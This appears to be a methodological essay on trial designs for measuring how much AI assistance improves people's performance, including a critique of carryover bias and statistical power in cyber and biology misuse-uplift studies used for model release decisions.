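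Behavioural researchers use a similar approach, the multiple-baseline design, when they have few participants and are teaching something that people can't unlearn. They measure everyone repeatedly and introduce the treatment to one person at a time. Suppose five novices start using the AI in five different sessions, in random order. If each person's marks jump only when they start using it, practice is an unlikely explanation, because those still waiting have done as many sessions without a jump. There are 120 possible orders, so if the AI had no effect, the jumps would match the start times by chance less than 1% of the time. The jumps have to be quick and clearly larger than each person's usual variation. Five people are also too few to estimate the average uplift for anyone else.

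### When the uplift changes with experience

Stepped-wedge trials become unreliable if researchers wrongly assume that the AI helps a person equally in every session with it. Suppose people get better at using the AI, so that it adds 10 marks in a person's first session with it, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. With the layout above and a correlation of 0.5, the standard analysis estimates that the AI adds about 7 marks, which is less than it adds in any session.

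In the last session, the late group gains 10 marks by getting the AI, but the other two groups also gain 10 from another session of experience with it. Because everyone improves equally, the analysis wrongly attributes the whole improvement to practice. If the uplift rose more steeply, from 2 marks to 20 and then 38, the AI's estimated effect would be about −3 marks. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) discusses this kind of reversal and gives the example of doctors who become more skilled at a new treatment.

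Researchers can instead estimate a separate uplift for each amount of experience, but they may need many more people. These are the numbers of people needed for the three-group layout, again for every 100 people in a parallel-group study with one session.

| What researchers estimate | People needed |
|---|---|
| One constant uplift | 40 |
| Uplift in a person's first AI session | 44 |
| Average uplift over three AI sessions | 78 |
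| Uplift in a person's third AI session | 178 |

*Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in trials that randomise whole groups, such as hospitals. Allowing the effect to change with experience commonly multiplied the required sample by 1.5 to 3, and often by much more. Extra measurements before anyone started the treatment helped considerably, but extra measurements at the end did little. The researchers suggest considering parallel groups when the long-term effect matters most.

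The AI may also change on a particular date, for example when its developer updates it. Lee and colleagues found that the constant-uplift analysis works fairly well with such changes, whereas an analysis that allows only for experience can get the sign of the effect wrong. They studied the two kinds of change separately, but an AI trial could easily have both. Afshar and Baumann could not control updates to their scribe, so they checked usage data every two weeks for sudden shifts. They found no evidence that the scribe's effect on wellbeing changed over time.

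Learning is another problem, because the late group has had two more unaided sessions than the early group when it gets the AI. If practice makes the AI less useful, the late group will gain less from its first session with the AI than the early group did. Even the more flexible analysis then combines the uplift for beginners with the uplift for people who have practised.

### Four groups instead of two

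To measure carryover directly, researchers need some people to stay in the same condition. L. N. Balaam's 1968 design has four equal groups: AI twice, AI then unaided, unaided then AI, and unaided twice. The design is strongly balanced, as the term is used in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, because each condition comes before every condition, including itself, equally often.

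A quarter of the participants still lose the AI, but researchers can compare them with people who never had it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that correspond to comparisons between these groups in the second session. The paper's design extends the idea to many sessions, in which some people start using the AI at different times and others stop. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

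*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations with 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. The trainees watched a 25-minute video workshop on diagnosing lung cancer, with or without an AI system's annotations on the example scans, and then diagnosed 30 scans with or without the AI. Average accuracy was 67.8% without AI at either stage, 71.0% with AI only in training, 75.5% with AI only in diagnosis, and 81.3% with both.

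| Effect | Second-session comparison | Result in He and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | AI for the first time, compared with never | +7.7 points |
| Habituation | AI again, compared with AI for the first time | +5.8 points |
| Skilling | Unaided after AI, compared with never having AI | +3.2 points |
| Global | AI throughout, compared with never | +13.5 points |

A two-order crossover would have included only the trainees who switched conditions. In the second session, the results would have been 75.5% with AI and 71.0% without it, an uplift of 4.5 points. The four groups show that the AI added 7.7 points after unaided training and 10.3 after AI training, although the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

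This wasn't a full version of Balaam's design, because nobody scored the training. It also used an instructor's video rather than independent work, which probably made it easier to learn from the AI. The positive skilling effect is therefore a poor guide to what happens when novices rush to finish a task with a chatbot.

The extra groups make the estimate of the uplift less precise. With a correlation of 0.5, Balaam's design needs about 43 people where a crossover needs 25. Even that figure assumes the uplift is the same in both sessions and carryover doesn't depend on which condition follows. But under the same assumptions, Balaam's design can measure the carryover gap with less than a third of the people a crossover would need.

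Those assumptions are doubtful for learning, as the example of practice that helps mainly with unaided work shows. Without them, researchers have to compare groups two at a time. Estimating the uplift after unaided practice then uses only half of the participants and requires about 150 people for every 100 in a parallel-group study, even after adjusting for participants' first marks.

If all four effects matter equally, unequal groups are better. For two sessions, Wang and Baiocchi's formula puts about 31% of people in the group that never has the AI, 25% in the group that always has it, 25% in the group that gets it only in the second session, and 18% in the group that loses it after the first. The group that never has the AI is the largest because three of the four comparisons use that group. Wang and Baiocchi derived the formula for tools that recommend a single decision, such as a diagnosis,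 but they expect the same ideas to apply to language models.

Researchers who want only the effect of steady access can drop the two groups that switch. *Maximin Efficiencies under Treatment-Dependent Costs and Outcome Variances* recommends considering this design when a treatment should continue, and notes that the design lets researchers test whether the effect changes over time.

The trial in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed the same principle by treating its first month as an induction period. Penda, a company that runs clinics, gave about half of its clinicians an AI tool that warns of possible mistakes. The tool ran invisibly for the others, so researchers could see when it would have warned them. After the first month, comparing the groups measures the tool's effect on clinicians who already know it, rather than on first-time users.

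### A crossover whose first session is the main result

Researchers can also run an ordinary crossover and declare in advance that the first session is the primary analysis and the pooled estimate is secondary. The primary analysis then avoids both carryover bias and the problems of testing for carryover first.

The study then needs as many people as a parallel-group study, since the second session adds nothing to the main result. The second session does give everyone a turn with the AI, and the secondary estimate may be much more precise if the gap is small. Liu and Zhang generally recommend collecting the second measurement because it often costs little. A survey question does cost little, but a second afternoon of building networks might double the cost.

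No recent AI assistance experiment seems to have declared its first session primary in this way. In Broccia and colleagues' study of ChatGPT and software requirements, students without ChatGPT scored about 8% higher on average over both sessions, but possible carryover makes that figure hard to interpret. Analyzing only the first session would have avoided this problem. With only 34 students, though, that analysis would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

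A pretest can reduce the number of people a study needs. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* describes crossovers that assess everyone before the first treatment. If pretest scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the first mark, the main analysis needs 75 people instead of 100. Researchers could also let the people who start with the AI keep it, which would turn the study into a waiting-list design.

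### Comparing the designs

The table shows how many people each design needs to match a parallel-group study of 100 people who each do one session. It assumes equally spread marks and a correlation of 0.5 between sessions, which is generous for most AI experiments.

| Design | What it estimates | People needed | Sessions per person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided baseline, then AI or unaided | Uplift after unaided practice | 75 | 2 | Doesn't describe beginners |
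| Waiting list | Uplift in the first session | 100 | 2 | The second session has no unaided group |
| Stepped wedge with three start dates | Average uplift while people have the AI | 40 if the uplift is constant, 78 if it changes with experience | 4 | Can be badly wrong if the analysis assumes a constant uplift |
| Balaam's four groups | Uplift and carryover | 43 if both are constant, 150 for uplift after practice if they aren't | 2 | Needs many people to avoid strong assumptions |
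| Same condition in both sessions | Average uplift over two sessions of steady access | 75 | 2 | Half of the people never get the AI |
| Crossover with the first session primary | Uplift in the first session | 100 | 2 | The second session doesn't make the main result more precise |

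## How do studies of dangerous tasks handle the problem?

The largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology avoided carryover by keeping each person in one condition. Two other misuse studies tested the same people with and without AI, and neither estimated how much carryover affected its results. In one, everyone worked without AI first, so the measured uplift could reflect practice and fatigue as well as AI. In the other, the measured uplift is probably too large for carryover to explain most of it.

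All three studies used models from 2024 or 2025, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Their designs still matter, because developers and governments increasingly use such studies to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Everyone without AI first

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B model helped people break into computer systems. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical jobs but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour using Llama on a different challenge of similar difficulty.

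With Llama, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

Because everyone followed the same order, these figures combine the effect of Llama with everything else that differed in the second hour.

| What else may have changed in the second hour | Effect on the measured uplift |
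|---|---|
| People had practised on the first challenge | Raises it |
| People were tired | Lowers it |
| Some sessions ran late and cut into people's meetings | Lowers it |
| People let Llama finish long answers so that observers could see them in full | Lowers it |
| The second challenge was easier or harder than the first | Raises or lowers it |

The novices' 22% gain is therefore compatible with very different uplifts from Llama. If practice alone raised their output by 22%, Llama had no effect. If practice raised it by only 5%, while fatigue and lost time lowered it by 20%, Llama must have raised it by about 45% (1.05 × 0.80 × 1.45 ≈ 1.22).

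Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent", and suggested that practice, time pressure, reluctance to interrupt the model or some combination of these confounding variables might explain the differences. Only practice supports their conclusion, because the other two would have hidden some of the uplift.

The experts' 6% drop hints that something lowered scores in the second hour. Experts presumably gained little from an hour's practice, so fatigue, lost time or a harder challenge could explain the drop. It could also be chance, or Llama may have slowed them down, as some of them complained.

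Starting half of each group with Llama would have required no extra people or sessions. The effects of practice, fatigue, late finishes and any difference between the challenges would then have largely cancelled out, leaving only the carryover gap. The study would still have been imprecise, since a crossover with 31 novices and a correlation of 0.25 between sessions has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of about 0.6 standard deviations and would often miss smaller ones.

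The researchers could also have kept the unaided first hour and then given Llama to a random half of each group. That would have removed the carryover gap as well, but with 31 novices, the smallest uplift the study could detect would have risen to about one standard deviation.

### Ten people who alternated

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study for the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices problems from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). People in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid AI, including AI summaries in search results.

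The study had two parts. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, switching between AI and no AI with each new question. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on long coding and design tasks. Each of them was assigned to only one condition, and most did only one task.

Overall, access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

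The results for six of the eight benchmarks come only from the ten people who alternated. These six are the Virology, Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests, World Class Biology, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows two of the six, along with results from the part of the study that used separate groups.

| Benchmark | Design | Novices with AI | Novices without AI | Experts without AI |
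|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Alternating | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Alternating | 41.3% | 10.4% | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" coding task | Separate groups | 77.8% | 16.7% | Not tested |
| Long-Form Virology | Separate groups | 53.4% | 58.2% | Not tested |

Zhang and colleagues do not describe the statistical model behind the figure of 4.16. Their models for other measures, such as how confident people sounded in their notes, account for differences between people and between questions, but not for the order of the questions or the condition of the previous one. They discuss several limitations, including the release of a new AI model halfway through the study, but not carryover.

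Adding a term for the previous condition would not have helped much, because under strict alternation the previous condition is always the opposite of the current one. Flipping a coin for each question would have avoided this problem without making the study harder to run.

### How much could carryover explain?

If carryover lasts for one question, strict alternation puts the whole carryover gap into the estimate. Dividing the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by about 1.81 converts it to standard deviations, so it can be compared with the results of the learning experiments described earlier. The odds ratio of 4.16 becomes an uplift of roughly 0.79 standard deviations. The next table shows what remains of this uplift after subtracting gaps as large as those in three of the learning experiments.

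| Assumed gap (standard deviations) | Experiment with a difference of this size | Odds ratio after removing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4.2 |
| 0.20 | Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | 2.9 |
| 0.42 | Liu and colleagues, reading | 1.9 |
| 0.74 | Shen and Tamkin | 1.1 |

The result stays statistically significant for gaps up to about 0.53 standard deviations. Only a gap like Shen and Tamkin's would remove nearly all of the uplift.

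The true gap was probably much smaller than that. Shen and Tamkin tested programmers on the software library they had just used. Zhang and colleagues' participants moved on to a new question, often from a different benchmark. Someone who has just failed to answer a question about a laboratory technique, with or without AI, has learned little that helps with the next question.

The experts' scores make a large gap even less likely. Suppose the AI gave no uplift on the virology test, and people did badly without it only because they had come to rely on it. Without that reliance, the novices would have scored 27.7% unaided, which is more than the experts scored. (The experts had at most 30 minutes per question and the novices up to 90, but it is hard to believe that an extra hour would make up for a career in virology.)

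The coding task gives some support too, since it shows a large uplift without alternation, although only about 15 people did it. Long-Form Virology also used separate groups, and the AI gave no uplift. This might suggest that alternation created the uplift elsewhere, but the researchers had given everyone the key research paper for that task, which removed much of the searching that an AI could have done for them.

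Carryover could also have made the uplift look too small. The AI may have taught people search terms or basic biology that helped them later when they worked without it. Such learning seems to have been modest, judging by the notes the researchers published. One participant who had used AI for a question about pathogens wrote that it felt more like finding answers than learning the underlying principles. Another reported learning a little from the AI's explanations, but nothing complex.

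A more serious weakness is that ten people supplied all the evidence on six benchmarks. The published task counts imply that they completed roughly 400 questions, or about 40 each. With that many answers, the study can estimate quite precisely how much the AI helped those ten people, but much less precisely how much it would help novices in general, who may be better or worse at using it. Without a description of the statistical model, readers can't tell whether the confidence interval accounts for these differences between people.

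The average also reflects a lot of practice, since each participant had answered about 20 questions with AI and about 20 without by the end. That may be an advantage in a study of misuse, because someone determined to cause harm would probably spend more than one afternoon trying.

### One condition for eight weeks

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without AI. Both groups had access to the internet. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together stand in for more dangerous work.

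Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups, so the training could raise people's skill with AI without making the two groups' prior experience differ. Nobody changed condition after that, so whatever people learned from the AI in the first week counts as part of its effect in the eighth. The trial therefore measured the effect of steady access rather than of a first session.

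The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Results on the separate tasks were more favourable to the AI. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Each person attempted several tasks in the same condition, so combining the tasks added information without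 anyone switching conditions.

The trial was imprecise mainly because the work was so hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rate without AI was 6.6%. At that rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%.

Using parallel groups made the results less precise. At a within-person correlation of 0.25, a crossover would in theory need only about 57 people to match the precision of 153 in parallel groups. Each person would have had to spend 16 weeks in the laboratory, so total laboratory time would have fallen by about a quarter.

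Even that saving was probably not possible. After eight weeks of learning to keep cells alive, no participant would have started the second period as a novice, so results from that period would have provided little evidence about beginners.

Keeping people in one condition for so long gives them more chances to break its rules or drop out, but the researchers seem to have controlled these risks well. They put the groups in separate rooms, blocked AI tools and messaging on the study's devices and network, and banned homework on the tasks. Four people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, split almost evenly between the groups.

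The long trial also showed that, between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A study lasting a single afternoon would have missed this change.

### What practitioners and guidelines recommend

Hong and colleagues' choice of parallel groups is typical of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, seven of which were at least partly about worst-case misuse. The practitioners didn't raise carryover as a challenge, but they did worry about a related kind of learning. One pointed out that someone new to generative AI may get little from it at first, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it.

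The median study had 110 participants. With parallel groups, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 0.53 standard deviations, or about 11 marks in the network example.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for designing and reporting such trials. It recommends treating a new claim about AI's effects as established only if P is below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05. It also suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To detect an effect of that size at the stricter threshold with 80% power, a parallel-group study would need about 330 to 590 people.

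A crossover could do the same with about 125 to 220 people at a correlation of 0.25, so researchers who adopt the stricter threshold have more reason to test people twice. But a stricter threshold protects only against errors due to chance. If an AI gives no uplift and the carryover gap is 0.2 standard deviations, a crossover with 220 people would produce a false positive about 5.5% of the time instead of 0.5%. That 5.5% is roughly the error rate the guideline was meant to improve on.

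The document's discussion of internal validity covers dropout, contamination between groups and changes to the AI during a study, but not carryover. Under one guideline, researchers should plan an analysis of how learning changes the AI's effect over time, and carryover would fit naturally there.

Its advice on null results is more directly useful for safety studies. Researchers who expect little or no effect should consider an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Wan and colleagues' main finding was that the uplift wasn't statistically significant. That doesn't show how large an uplift the data could exclude, and with 31 novices, they could probably exclude only a large one.

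### Why missed uplift costs more

A study that exaggerates uplift may lead a developer to delay a model or add unnecessary safeguards. That matters, but a better study can correct the mistake. A study that misses uplift may lead the developer to release a model that helps people do serious harm, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the files needed to run it), nobody can recall them.

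Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can create false confidence or lead to needlessly burdensome rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise lists complacency and underinvestment in safety among the results of underestimating AI.

The difference in harm between the two possible mistakes affects how much evidence a developer needs. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as harmful as holding back a safe one. Holding a model back is then the better choice whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A study that leaves a 10% chance of dangerous uplift would not justify release, even though the model is probably safe.

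In a crossover, a negative carryover gap can hide dangerous uplift. Suppose again that the danger threshold is 15 marks, and that researchers call a model safe if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is below that threshold. The next table shows how often they would wrongly call a model safe when its true uplift is exactly 15 marks, given a standard deviation of 20 marks and a correlation of 0.25.

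| People in the crossover | No carryover gap | Gap of −8 marks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5% | 18% |
| 110 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 90% |

With a gap of +8 marks, this mistake would happen less than 2.5% of the time, so a crossover is conservative if people learn less with the AI. The mistake becomes more likely when the AI teaches well. This is a problem for a safety study because an AI that teaches well may be especially dangerous. Its users keep what they have learned even if the developer later closes their accounts.

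But carryover may not be the main reason studies underestimate uplift. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI models working alone scored 49% on the molecular biology test, while novices using AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%. People who trusted the models more, or knew better how to use them, might have gained far more than the study measured, and correcting for carryover would not show this.

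### When few people are eligible

Some bias may be worth accepting if the alternative is a study too small to be informative. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, and the specialists who might stand in for them are scarce and expensive. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier uplift studies with only 8 to 10 participants. At that size, a parallel-group comparison can detect only very large effects.

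The next table shows how uncertain the estimate is if researchers think the carryover gap could be anything from −8 to 8 marks. It again assumes a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.25. The last column widens the pooled interval by 4 marks on each side, because half of the gap enters the estimate.

| People | First session only | Both sessions, assuming no gap | Both sessions, allowing for the gap |
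|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±17.5 marks | ±10.7 marks | ±14.7 marks |
| 50 | ±11.1 marks | ±6.8 marks | ±10.8 marks |
| 110 | ±7.5 marks | ±4.6 marks | ±8.6 marks |
| 200 | ±5.5 marks | ±3.4 marks | ±7.4 marks |

With up to about 58 participants, the crossover gives a narrower range than the first session alone, even after allowing for carryover. In larger studies, the first session alone gives the narrower range. A crossover is therefore easiest to defend for a study of 20 specialists. The argument is weaker for novices, who are easier to find, unless laboratory space or supervision limits how many can take part.

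Researchers have to allow for carryover in their conclusions as well as in their planning. Suppose 20 specialists complete a crossover and the estimated uplift is 4 marks. If the researchers assume there is no gap, the upper limit is 14.7 marks, just below the danger threshold of 15, and they might call the model safe. Allowing for the gap raises the limit to 18.7. The first session alone would put the limit at 21.5 if it gave the same estimate. The crossover narrows the range, but 20 people are still too few to rule out a dangerous uplift.
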